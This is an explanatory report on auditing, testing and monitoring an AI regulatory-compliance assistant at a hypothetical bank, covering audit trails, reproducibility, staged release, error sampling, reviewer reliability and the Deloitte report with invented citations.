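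Some parts of this map deserve more trust than others. Ordinary software extracts the lowest layer, the messages and tool results, and keeps references back to the original transcript. It also flags lines it doesn't recognise instead of dropping them. A language model then groups these records and adds the links. A "supports" link is therefore that model's interpretation, and an auditor still has to read the provision. The tool logs how it built the map, which helps reviewers tell the agent's mistakes from mistakes in the tracing.

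Kim and colleagues demonstrate LEDGER on a data-analysis session and a coding session. A claim about data often traces to a table, and a software change often traces to a test that passed or failed. Deciding whether a paragraph of law supports a finding more often requires judgement, so the links are likely to be less reliable in compliance work.

Wang and colleagues surveyed 71 works and found three gaps. Few systems keep detailed records and use them for several purposes, such as verifying answers, finding faults and supporting audits. None of the benchmarks they catalogued evaluates the complete chain from source to action. Few works report records that reveal tampering or that someone has formally vouched for. The researchers chose the works by following citations from 15 starting papers and had no independent second reviewer, so they may have missed relevant systems.

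Without a benchmark, a bank has to test its own records. Someone outside the project can pick ten of the assistant's answers at random and try to answer the auditor's five questions about each from the trail alone. The tester should also alter a copy of the trail and confirm that the check detects the change. This takes about a day and is best done before launch, while missing fields are easy to add.

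### Answers that don't repeat and models that change

Auditors like to repeat a procedure to see whether they get the same result. This works for a spreadsheet, but a language model may give a different answer to the same request. Ren and colleagues cite a study of financial agents in which frontier models repeated their decisions on identical inputs 50% to 96% of the time. Some small models repeated theirs almost perfectly but were accurate only 20% to 42% of the time, so a bank that chose a model for repeatability alone could end up with a worse one.

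Failure to reproduce an error is weak evidence that it never happened. Suppose the assistant wrongly grants the weekend extension in 10% of runs. The chance that ten reruns all give the right answer is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

An auditor would need 29 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. Auditors therefore have to use the stored answer as evidence of what the assistant told the user, and can use reruns to measure how stable the system is.

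When a rerun gives a different answer, the cause may be chance, a different input or a different model. An auditor can narrow this down by giving the model the passages stored in the record instead of rerunning the search. If the answers still vary from run to run, the variation is due to chance. If they are consistent but differ from the original, a changed model or instruction is more likely.

Vendors of hosted models make this harder by updating them without notice, so staff may be using a different version from the one the bank tested. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework recognises that banks may adapt their testing to systems that give varying answers or change continuously. The bank should ask for a fixed, dated version and advance notice of its withdrawal. If the vendor offers neither, the bank can run the same few questions every Monday and store the answers. If the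 answers change between 2 and 9 November, the auditor then knows which week to examine. Random variation can look like an update, so the bank should ask each question several times in each run.

A local model is easier to audit, because a fingerprint of the model file shows whether anyone has replaced it. The search software and document collection need version numbers whether the model is local or hosted remotely.

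Vendors' descriptions of their models can also be wrong. Ren and colleagues cite an audit of six models from 2026 whose knowledge cutoffs were three to six months earlier than the vendors stated. A bank that relied on the stated date might wrongly assume that a model's knowledge covered an amendment.

### What the OCC's framework asks about

The Assurance pillar of the OCC framework includes "Documentation & Auditability" and "Internal Audit & Independent Challenge", two of the framework's sixteen components. Test results from the launch show only that the controls worked then, so the bank also needs dated evidence from the months since.

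The OCC expects to update the framework regularly, so a bank that organises its files around the components should note which edition it used. State-supervised banks can check their files against the documents listed in the state examiners' playbook that Pape reported on.

The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework itself and discloses that a human reviewed, edited and approved the text. Many organisations disclose less, but a bank's own record would also need to identify the reviewer and what they changed.

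Independent challenge means critical review by people who did not build the system and do not gain from its approval. The opinion piece in American Banker argues that Enron's risk committee and WorldCom's internal audit existed on paper but were not designed to challenge decisions. Evidence of challenge includes an objection that delayed a launch, a pass mark the reviewers raised, or a use they refused. If a year of minutes contains only approvals, an examiner has reason to look more closely.

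### Who may test, and how they stay independent

At the invented bank, the head of compliance owns the assistant and the compliance analysts use it. They should test it, because they know the rules best, but they can't challenge it independently. Someone in the risk department could run the acceptance test, using questions that neither the vendor nor the project team has seen, and report to an executive other than the head of compliance.

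Internal audit then examines whether that testing was sound. Its staff can repeat some of the tests, choose their own cases and draw samples directly from the audit trail. They shouldn't help design or select the assistant, so they can comment on a draft test plan only if the risk department makes the decision and the record shows who made it.

The external auditor tests whatever it intends to rely on. The auditor's firm shouldn't also configure or validate the assistant if it would then be auditing its own work. A small bank without a separate risk team could hire a different outside reviewer.

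Internal audit can also lose its independence in a less visible way, by checking the compliance team's conclusions with the same assistant that team used. Both may then miss the same paragraph, so their agreement adds little assurance. Ren and colleagues propose an AI tool for auditors that avoids part of this problem. Ordinary software keeps the records and performs the reruns, the model only sorts cases and drafts findings from those records, and a person signs off. They argue that without such records, a language model that audits another one produces only more unverified claims.

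The table sets out one way to divide the work. Local law may require more, especially notices to the supervisor.

| Stage | Internal audit needs | External auditor needs | Supervisor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Permitted-use statement, test plan and results, names of testers and approvers, a trial of the audit trail | Notice if the assistant will affect the accounts or the controls behind them | Purpose, risk tier and reasons, ready on request |
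| During use | Read-only access to the trail, a list of changes and waivers, results of later tests | Records behind any answer that supports a figure or disclosure | Evidence that controls still work, along with material changes and incidents |
| After an error | A protected copy of the trail, all affected answers, proof of the repair | The effect on the accounts, including possible fines, and on evidence it has already used | Any late or corrected report, and the cause, extent and repair of the fault |

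Internal auditors should have their own access to the audit trail before launch. If they have to ask the compliance department for each extract, the department under review chooses what they see.

After an error, the bank has to trace the fault back to its source and forward to everything it affected. Ren and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional trading agent that stores a belief based on an altered headline. The belief leads to two share purchases, but a bond trade made between them doesn't depend on it. A good review identifies both purchases and leaves the bond trade alone. At the bank, the same search would start from the filter that dropped Article 5(5). The team would list every answer for which the filter removed a paragraph of Article 5 and recheck them. They can do this only if the records include the dropped passages.

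Software can help people look for the causes of a failure, but they shouldn't rely on it to find them. Ren and colleagues cite a benchmark of failed runs by teams of AI agents, on which the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in only 14.2%.

### When an output can count as audit evidence

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the bank sent its Saturday report on time. Ren and colleagues rank evidence much as an auditor would, with a system's own account at the bottom and confirmation from outside the firm at the top. Applied to this case, the ranking looks like this:

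1. The assistant writes that the bank reported on time. This is only a claim.
2. The bank's filing software shows that it sent the report at 13:20. This is an internal record, and its value depends on who could have changed it.
3. The auditor reads Article 5, works out the 14:00 deadline from the time of classification, and compares it with the filing time.
4. The supervisor's receipt confirms that the report arrived at 13:20.

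Ren and colleagues also include inspecting a model's internals, which rarely helps with a question like this one. The assistant may have helped the auditor find Article 5, but the conclusion is based on the regulation, the times and the receipt.

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards most countries use, issues ISA 500 on audit evidence. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for auditors of companies listed in the United States, issues its counterpart, AS 1105. Under both, auditors have long had to judge whether evidence is relevant and reliable, and they generally give more weight to evidence from independent sources outside the company. The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) issues its own version of ISA 500.

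Under both standards, auditors should also consider whether information produced by the company is accurate and complete. That information includes the audit trail, so an auditor has to test the trail before relying on it. If 60 records drawn at random are all complete and match other sources, the 3/*n* rule supports the claim that the defect rate is below 5%.

Once the auditor has tested the audit trail, a stored answer is good evidence of what the system wrote. The analyst's correction in record 1147 is good evidence that a review took place and changed the result. Neither proves that the bank complies with Article 5, because the auditor needs the rule and the facts to establish that.

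Most of the assistant's work will never concern the external auditor, because it doesn't affect the financial statements. Some of it could, for example if the bank relied on the assistant's gap analysis to decide that it faced no fine for late reports and therefore set no money aside.

### How much to keep

Full logs make audits easier, but they also collect the bank's most sensitive questions in one place. Over a year, the logs might contain details of outages, weak controls, customers and employees under suspicion. Morrison Foerster notes that under the OCC's framework a bank's data governance may cover the prompts, outputs and logs that a system creates, and that privacy controls may limit data collection and retention.

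One solution is to keep the text of questions and answers in a restricted store and put only their fingerprints in the chain. The bank can then delete a text when its retention period ends without breaking the chain, because the fingerprint stays. Ojewale and colleagues suggest a similar split, in which fingerprints and redacted summaries point to fuller logs that fewer people can access.

Fingerprints of short, predictable texts need extra protection. An eight-digit customer number has only 100 million possible values, so a computer can try them all within minutes. The bank should add a long random value to each text before computing the fingerprint, keep that value in the restricted store, and delete it together with the text.

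**Retention.** According to Ren and colleagues, US broker-dealers that keep electronic records must either use storage that nobody can overwrite or keep an audit trail that lets them recreate altered and deleted records. The EU's AI Act requires firms to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, though the assistant in the example would not normally be high-risk. Neither rule settles whether prompts and retrieved passages count as records a firm must keep.

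The bank therefore has to choose its own retention periods where the law sets none. It makes sense to keep the record of a gap analysis for as long as the procedure is in use and someone could still question it. The bank can delete the record of a search sooner if the search led to no decision. Once the bank discovers an error, it should suspend automatic deletion for every record the error may have affected.

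**Legal privilege.** Many legal systems protect confidential communications between a client and a lawyer. An analyst who types "did we break the reporting rule last December?" into an assistant can't assume the question is protected, and an opponent in a lawsuit may later demand the log. Switching off logging would hide the question, but the bank would also lose evidence that staff raised the issue and dealt with it. It is better to have the bank's lawyers direct such investigations in a separate workspace, and to record only the time, user and fingerprint in the general trail.

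Lawyers should also decide what leaves the bank. A US statute lets banks give privileged material to their supervisors without losing the privilege against others. The statute doesn't cover external auditors, and US courts have often found that showing them a lawyer's advice ends the privilege.

**Undisclosed search results.** Some vendors may refuse to disclose which passages their search returned, as the organisers of the AI Act challenge feared. Without that information, the bank would know that the answer in record 1147 omitted paragraph 5, but not whether the search, the filter or the drafting caused the omission. It also couldn't find other answers with the same fault.

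The bank could ask the vendor to store the passages and send a signed fingerprint of them with each answer. The vendor would reveal the passages only to an auditor or after an error, and the fingerprint would show whether they had changed. Ojewale and colleagues propose signed references of this kind for firms that can't share their raw logs. Auditors would still need to test whether the search found everything relevant, because a signature can't show that.

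If the vendor refuses this too, the bank can limit the product to uses where staff search the rulebook themselves and record what they find. The bank would have to rule out an agent that closes outages without review, because no one there could later show which rules were in the agent's input.

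## Running a live trial, reviewing answers and monitoring errors

Suppose the invented bank has chosen a product that passed its private tests and now wants it to answer staff questions about the rules, roughly 1,000 a month. This new use has its own permitted-use statement. The tests showed how the product handles questions that two experts had checked, but they couldn't show what staff will ask or what staff will do with the answers.

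### What changes outside the test

A test question usually contains the facts needed to answer it, but a user might type "payments down since 7, when do we report?" without saying when the incident was classified or which company it concerns. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) warns that models are likely to invent things when they answer despite missing facts. It considers the most worrying outcome, and probably the most common, to be a model accepting a user's mistaken premise and building on it. These are predictions, not measurements, about people who represent themselves in court. Compliance staff know more law, but a tired manager could still include an unchecked assumption in a question, such as "it's Saturday, so we have until Monday noon, right?"

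The bank's internal policies add a second set of rules, so a useful answer about an outage gives both the regulation's deadline and the bank's one-hour limit for telling the head of compliance, and labels each with its source.

Real questions also involve confidential documents. An assistant that can search every file may reveal the contents of a file the user isn't allowed to open. Before the trial, a tester should log in with a junior employee's account and ask about a restricted file.

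Users also change, and someone who has received fifty correct answers may stop opening the sources. A wrong answer at the bank can delay a report or end up in a procedure that staff follow for years, whereas in a benchmark it only loses the product one point.

### Four stages of release

The bank can limit the damage by releasing the assistant in stages. The invented bank set its own thresholds, shown below, before the trial.

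| Stage | What happens | Start when | Stop when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | The assistant answers past questions that the bank has already settled | It has passed the private tests and the check of access rights | It relies on a rule not in force on the relevant date, or reveals a restricted file |
| Shadow trial | The assistant answers today's questions, but staff work without its answers | At least 95% of replayed answers are right and none is seriously wrong | It makes a serious error, or clearly more than 5% of answers are wrong |
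| Reviewed use | Staff receive an answer after a specialist has approved it | At most 5% of shadow answers are wrong, and reviewers catch at least 80% of planted errors | A serious error reaches a user, the catch rate falls below 80%, or reviewers can't keep up |
| Limited unreviewed use | Staff receive answers to one narrow type of question directly | 299 randomly chosen answers of that type contain no error, and the bank can reverse any mistake | It makes a serious error, or the model, search settings or relevant rules change |

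When a stop condition occurs, the bank returns to an earlier stage until it has found and fixed the cause.

**Replay** takes little work because the archived questions already have answers. The bank first has to remove its old memos from the document collection, or the assistant may copy the answers from them. It also has to supply the rules in force at the time of each question. Archived questions are often more complete than live ones because a colleague has usually added missing facts before filing.

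The shadow trial uses questions as they arrive. When the assistant and the staff member disagree, a specialist decides who is right without knowing who gave which answer. The trial therefore measures how often staff are wrong as well as how often the assistant is. Stanford University (2026) describes a blind study in which 16 law professors made nearly 3,000 comparisons of answers to students' questions about contract law. They flagged the AI answers as potentially misleading or harmful far less often than answers written by fellow professors. Results may differ for questions about a rulebook, so the bank needs its own comparison.

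**Reviewed use** is the first stage in which the assistant can influence a decision. It is also the first real test of the reviewers, who may check less carefully once they face a queue of answers every morning.

**Limited unreviewed use** suits requests such as "show me Article 5(1) as it stands today", where the user sees the text and a mistake is easy to undo. The agent that closes outages shouldn't be allowed to run without review on the same evidence.

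### How many answers to check

The figure of 299 refines the earlier estimate that about 300 random cases without an error support, with 95% confidence, an error rate below 1%. It is the smallest sample that would come out clean less than 5% of the time if 1% of answers were wrong:

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 4.95%.

If even one answer is wrong, the sample no longer supports the claim, and the bank would need a total of 473 answers with no other errors to support the same limit. It should choose the sample size in advance, because if it keeps checking answers until the result looks good, the stated confidence level is no longer correct.

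The calculation assumes that the checkers catch every error in the sample. If they catch only 80%, finding no errors in 299 answers supports an error rate below 1.25%, and the bank would need to find none in 373 answers to support a rate below 1%.

For reviewed use, the earlier formula for errors that get past reviewers gives a monthly total:

- 1,000 answers a month × 5% wrong = 50 wrong answers
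- 50 × 80% caught = 40 corrected
- 50 − 40 = 10 wrong answers that reach staff

That is 120 wrong answers a year from a system that meets both of the bank's targets. If reviewers get busier and catch only half of the wrong answers, 25 get through each month. If volume triples, 30 get through, even if the system and the reviewers perform as well as before. The bank therefore has to decide whether it can accept ten wrong answers a month, as well as whether it can accept an error rate of 1%.

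### A separate sample for serious errors

Most of those ten errors might be harmless, such as a reference to the wrong paragraph. Suppose two of the month's 1,000 answers are seriously wrong, for example because they tell staff that no report is due when one is. If the bank checks 50 random answers a month, there is only about a 10% chance that the sample includes either of them. At that rate, 24 serious errors occur in a year, and there is a 29% chance that the checks find none of them.

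A better approach is to sample the questions where a mistake would do the most harm. Suppose 100 of the monthly answers concern a deadline or whether a duty applies at all, and both serious errors are among them. Checking 50 of these takes the same effort and has a 75% chance of including at least one of the errors, while checking all 100 would include both.

The bank still needs a smaller random sample of everything else, because serious errors can turn up where nobody expected them. It shouldn't add the two samples together. If 3 of 50 high-risk answers are wrong and 1 of 50 others, the combined figure of 4% is misleading, because high-risk answers make up half the sample but only a tenth of the total. The proper estimate is

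(100 × 6% + 900 × 2%) / 1,000 = 2.4%.

Sending reviewers the answers about which the model seems least certain is a poor way to catch confident mistakes. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested this approach on financial questions with three small open-weight models. When reviewers could check 20% of answers, methods based on the model's visible uncertainty caught 7% to 25% of the confident errors, compared with about 20% for a random sample. Methods that read the model's internal activity caught 26% to 40%, but a bank can use these only if it can access that activity, which usually means running the model locally.

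### Whether reviewers catch errors

The 80% catch rate is the least certain number in these calculations. Abioye (2026), a product lead who works on litigation software, writes that Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of Wharton found that users accepted a wrong but confident and plausible AI answer 80% of the time. At that rate, 40 of the bank's 50 wrong answers would get through each month. This is a second-hand account from someone in the industry, and ordinary users are not trained reviewers, so the finding is a reason for caution rather than an estimate of the bank's own rate.

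Experiments with professionals have had similar results. In one, auditors used a data test that revealed a possible sign of fraud. Of those who had built the test themselves, 54% said that more work was needed and took the matter to their boss or the company's management, compared with 26% of those who had inherited it, according to AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests*. Staff who review a vendor's assistant are in a similar position to the second group, although the auditors' tool wasn't a language model. In a randomised experiment described in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, more than 1,300 teachers took part, and they were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade when they believed that an AI system had given it.

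Experience seems to help reviewers. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that in a study of accountants, senior staff stepped in when the system's confidence dropped, while junior staff were more likely to accept its output even when it was flagged as uncertain. A bank that has its newest analysts review answers because the work looks routine may therefore get little protection from the review.

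Reviewers can also be too sceptical. In an experiment described by the Illinois CPA Society (2026), experienced auditors discounted good advice because AI had supported it, and then accepted more aggressive estimates from management. A bank should count how often reviewers change a correct answer to a wrong one, as well as how often they miss an error.

Whether a review catches an error depends as much on the kind of error as on the reviewer. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that commercial legal tools often cite real cases that don't support the stated principle, which a reader discovers only by opening the case. Polished writing makes errors harder to notice. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models wrote judgments for the qualifying exam for members of Poland's National Board of Appeal. Every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions,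 yet the expert jury at first thought the judgments looked legally valid.

Warnings have a limited effect. Scientific American reports a Boston University study in which students who had heard that ChatGPT summarises sources inaccurately checked its summaries more often. A similar warning about mathematics had no significant effect, and some participants said they checked less because of time pressure. Finding errors first-hand may work better. Among students surveyed for *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), those who had repeatedly found invented citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. The survey doesn't show that the experience caused the difference, since people who check more also find more errors.

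Software can do some of the checking. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) presents a test of 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with planted citation errors. GPT-5, working as an agent, found 84.4% of the errors but had an F1 score of only 55.0%. If both figures come from the same pooled results, about six in ten of its alarms were false. The agent could still be useful for a short gap analysis, where a person can look into every alarm, but a team that handles 1,000 answers a month would get more alarms than it could check.

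The bank can also measure how well its own reviewers catch errors by mixing wrong answers into a practice queue during the shadow trial, when nothing goes out to staff. The planted errors should include omissions, such as a missing weekend exception. If reviewers catch 32 of 40, the Wilson formula puts their true catch rate between about 65% and 90%. At 50 wrong answers a month, about 5 to 17 would get through. The bank should repeat the exercise a few months into reviewed use, with safeguards that remove the planted answers before anyone can act on them.

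### Time saved after checking

Whether an assistant saves time depends largely on how people check its answers. Suppose a specialist takes 20 minutes to answer a question unaided. With the assistant, asking takes 2 minutes and checking the cited paragraphs takes 8. If 5% of answers are wrong and the specialist has to start again, that adds an average of 1 minute. The total is 11 minutes, a saving of 45%. However, checking only the cited paragraphs would not have caught the wrong answer "noon on Monday". If the reviewer also searches the rulebook for missing exceptions, checking might take 15 minutes, and the saving drops to 10%.

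Controlled trials show that AI can make legal work faster and better, at least for students. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned law students to work with a retrieval-based legal tool, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or without AI. The trial had 127 participants, according to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*. Productivity rose significantly in five of six tasks, by 50% to 130%. Students using the retrieval tool produced no more invented material than those working without AI, while those using o1-preview produced more, according to BABL AI's *Study Shows Legal AI Tools Can Improve Work Quality, Speed*. The tools date from 2024, and their makers provided free access but no funding.

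The order in which people work also matters. Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* summarises a later trial with about 100 law students. Those who used AI to combine source materials did that task 50% to 70% better than the others, and faster. When everyone later used AI to revise a memo, weak drafts often improved but strong ones sometimes got worse. A specialist with a sound answer should therefore be cautious about accepting the assistant's rewrite.

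*Transforming AI from Generalist Tools to Specialised Teammates* (Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop, 2025) gives an estimate closer to compliance work. It compares a small specialist model with general ones on 713 pages of anti-money-laundering rules. The models labelled each page with the obligations it contains, chosen from a list of 164. The specialist had an F1 score of 0.58, and the best general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had 0.42.

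| Way of working | Machine time | Human time | Total | Human time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | None | 30–36 hours | 30–36 hours | – |
| Checking Gemini 2.5 Pro | About 5 hours | 24–27 hours | 29–32 hours | 20–25% |
| Checking the specialist model | About 5 minutes | 18–21 hours | 18–21 hours | About 40% |

The last column is calculated from their figures. They put the general model's saving at about 10% because they include the five hours of machine time, when the analyst could do something else.

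The researchers did not time these hours but asked the annotation team at RegGenome, the company that makes the specialist model, to estimate them. Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop nevertheless write in their executive summary that the specialist approach "reduced human review time", as if they had measured it. Ashton-Lelliott works for RegGenome, and Wardrop founded the Cambridge research project from which it grew. The test was also based on the company's own list of labels, which the specialist model had been trained on and the general models had not.

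The estimates are still useful as a rough guide to workload. Even with the better model, people would spend 18 to 21 hours on 713 pages, or more than a minute and a half per page. The study doesn't show how many wrong labels would remain after that review. It also predates the models of 2026, so a bank shouldn't use it to choose between a specialist model and a current general one.

The amount of revision an AI-assisted draft needs may also be worth measuring. In a small British comparison, two researchers each reviewed the same kind of evidence, one with AI tools and one without. According to MLex's *UK 'human vs AI' evidence review experiment prompts call for further study* (2025), the AI-assisted review took less time and reached similar quality, but the report needed more revision. With only one person on each side, the difference could reflect how the two people write.

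### Deployments with published results

Measured results from compliance assistants inside banks are hard to find, and the better-documented cases come from related work. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) evaluated a system for checking funding applications on about 7,000 fields from 200 applications. On average, 76% of the system's checks needed no human intervention.

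That figure is easy to misread because it includes both correct checks and obviously wrong ones, such as those with a misplaced digit, and an evaluator often has to look at a check to know which group it belongs to. The remaining 24% comes to about eight fields per application. The paper also uses "false positive" to mean an error the system missed, while many readers would expect it to mean a false alarm. A bank that compares products on false positives should ask each vendor what the term means.

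The FCA's *Money Talks* (2025) reports two pilots on guidance for consumers. In one, FCA researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write simpler definitions of financial terms. The models seemed to simplify the terms accurately, but they are old and the task was easier than applying a rule. The more lasting lesson is that thorough testing takes work from experts as well as automated checks. The UK's Department for Business and Trade's *Regulatory Language Processor* project used language models to tag regulatory texts, which helps people find rules but doesn't interpret them.

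The service closest to a bank's needs has the weakest evidence. Simmons & Simmons' *Hybrid AI regulatory analysis* (2026) describes a service for financial institutions that combines generative AI with review by lawyers to keep inventories of the rules in several jurisdictions. The law firm says this reduces manual effort while ensuring legal accuracy. Both claims rest only on the word of the firm, which sells the service. A bank considering such a product should ask how many entries lawyers corrected, how many hours they spent, and what errors clients found afterwards.

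### The Deloitte report

A report by the consulting firm Deloitte shows how weak review can leave errors in work that experts have signed. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) commissioned an independent review of the IT system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The contract was worth A$440,000, and the 237-page report was dated 4 July 2025. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, found up to 20 errors in it, according to the Associated Press (2025).

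The letters released by DEWR show several kinds of error. The report cited two books that the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford never wrote. It cited a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title and, according to the complaint, used it to support design principles although the article argues against a related policy. It also misdescribed a Federal Court case and, according to the Associated Press, included a made-up quotation from a judge. Rudge considered this the most serious error, because the report was effectively an audit of the department's legal compliance.

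DEWR had approved AI tools for analysing computer code. Deloitte staff also used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise the court case, which the firm described as publishing-related tasks. The firm acknowledged that the tools had probably contributed to the errors. Staff may have seen these tasks as tidying up, which would explain why nobody checked the results as research. A permitted-use statement that ruled out generating citations could have stopped them.

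Nobody checked the report by opening every source. A library catalogue search would have exposed the two books within minutes, and searching the judgment for the quoted words would have exposed the quotation. The Carney article would have taken longer to check, because someone had to read it and compare its argument with the report's. Even if the report had 200 references and each took five minutes, the check would have taken about 17 hours.

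No one at Deloitte or the department caught the errors before publication. Rudge discovered them after recognising a colleague's name next to an implausible title. On 22 August a journalist asked the department about the errors. The department demanded answers from Deloitte the same day, and later complained that Deloitte had apologised without mentioning AI as the cause. In September it asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract. According to a statement by the Australian Greens, who wanted a full refund, the Finance Department learned of the errors from the media (*Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*).

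Deloitte's chief risk officer then directed a new review of the whole report. The firm corrected the references, rewrote the case summary, disclosed the approved AI tools and stood by its findings. On 14 October its chief executive apologised and accepted in a letter to the department that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025).

A similar problem appeared a year later in Western Australia, where a A$166,000 Deloitte study of university mergers contained invented references (Stanciuc, 2026, *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*). Deloitte called them minor errors. Guardian Australia then found wrong totals in the appendix, including A$399 million for two costs that add up to A$659 million. Stanciuc doesn't attribute the wrong sums to AI, and a check of the references would not have found them. When an invented source is found, it is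 sensible to recheck everything else the same people reviewed.

### Monitoring after launch

The easiest way to learn about errors is from users. A "report a problem" button next to each answer should record the answer automatically, so that users only have to describe what seems wrong. But users report only the errors they notice, so a month without reports may mean that the answers were good or that everyone stopped checking. The bank therefore also needs to review a random sample of answers itself.

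Suppose 5% of the assistant's answers were wrong during the shadow trial, and each month the bank now checks 100 random drafts before they go to review. If the error rate hasn't changed, the bank should expect five errors a month. It would find ten or more less than 3% of the time, so ten is a reasonable threshold for investigating. If the error rate doubles to 10%, the bank has a 55% chance of reaching that threshold in any one month and an 80% chance of reaching it at least once in two months. A sample of this size can therefore take months to reveal even a large increase in errors.

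The bank should record the number of false claims as well as the number of faulty answers. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) draws this distinction. If two of the forty findings in a gap analysis are wrong, the error rate is 100% when counted by answer but 5% when counted by claim. The bank should also record the severity of each false claim, because neither rate shows whether one of the two wrong findings would cause a late report.

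Some events call for a new test at once:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The vendor changes the model | Put unreviewed answers back under review and rerun the held-back test questions |
| A rule changes | Revise the questions that depend on it, test before the change applies, and withdraw saved answers |
| The bank changes the documents or search settings | Check that the search still finds the right passages and that the filter keeps them |
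| New users or a new type of question | Treat it as a new use, starting with a shadow trial |
| A serious error | Suspend that type of question and look for similar answers |
| None of these for three months | Rerun the test anyway |

Rule changes need particular care because a model can confidently apply the old law. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* tested AI assistants on Indian contract law. Meta AI made high-confidence errors 31.7% of the time, often by applying rules from before an amendment, compared with 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT. Meta AI's average stated confidence was 9.1 out of 10. An assistant that searches current texts should do better, but staff can't rely on it to sound unsure when the law has changed.

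Random variation can also look like a decline after a model update. When Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop ran the same test on GPT-5 five times, its score for a given detailed label differed between runs by an average of about six percentage points. The bank should therefore look at which answers changed as well as the total score.

### A fallback for Saturday morning

If the assistant fails at 10:30 on the Saturday of the outage, the bank still has to report by 14:00. Staff should have a fallback they can use within minutes: a short table of deadlines that a specialist keeps up to date, a link to the official text, and the phone number of someone on call. It must work without the assistant's search software, which may have failed too.

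In an industry survey cited by Mondaq, financial firms say they build backup systems and kill switches into their AI applications. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reports that US bank examiners have asked about contingency plans for AI failures. A plan on file is little evidence that staff can work without the assistant, so the bank should switch it off for a morning twice a year and time how long staff take to answer five questions. People who haven't opened the rulebook for months may be slower than the plan assumes. The person on call also needs authority to switch off the assistant when it is running but giving wrong answers, a failure that is harder to notice than a crash.

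### Correcting past advice

Fixing a software fault doesn't correct the answers already given. Suppose that on 20 November the bank discovers that its filter has been dropping exceptions from Article 5. The audit records show that this affected 60 answers. Specialists recheck them, starting with those about deadlines that haven't passed yet, and find that nine were wrong. Nobody had acted on seven of these, but one had been written into a procedure and another had led to a late report.

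The bank then has to tell everyone who received the nine answers what was wrong, what the correct answer is, and what they need to do. It also corrects the procedure and any training slides that repeat it. Lawyers decide what to tell the supervisor about the late report, and the bank should ask them without waiting for the software repair. UK Human Rights Blog's *Another cautionary tale about AI “hallucinations” in legal research* (2026) describes a case in which nobody had checked the sources and staff failed to escalate or correct the error once it was known.

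A correction should state plainly what changed. In its public notice on the replaced Deloitte report, DEWR (2025) mentions "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes", although Deloitte had also rewritten its summary of a court case. A reader who had relied on that summary would not learn from the notice that it was wrong. At the bank, the old answer should stay in the records with a link to the correction, and the nine questions should go into the private test set, so that the next version of the assistant has to answer them correctly.
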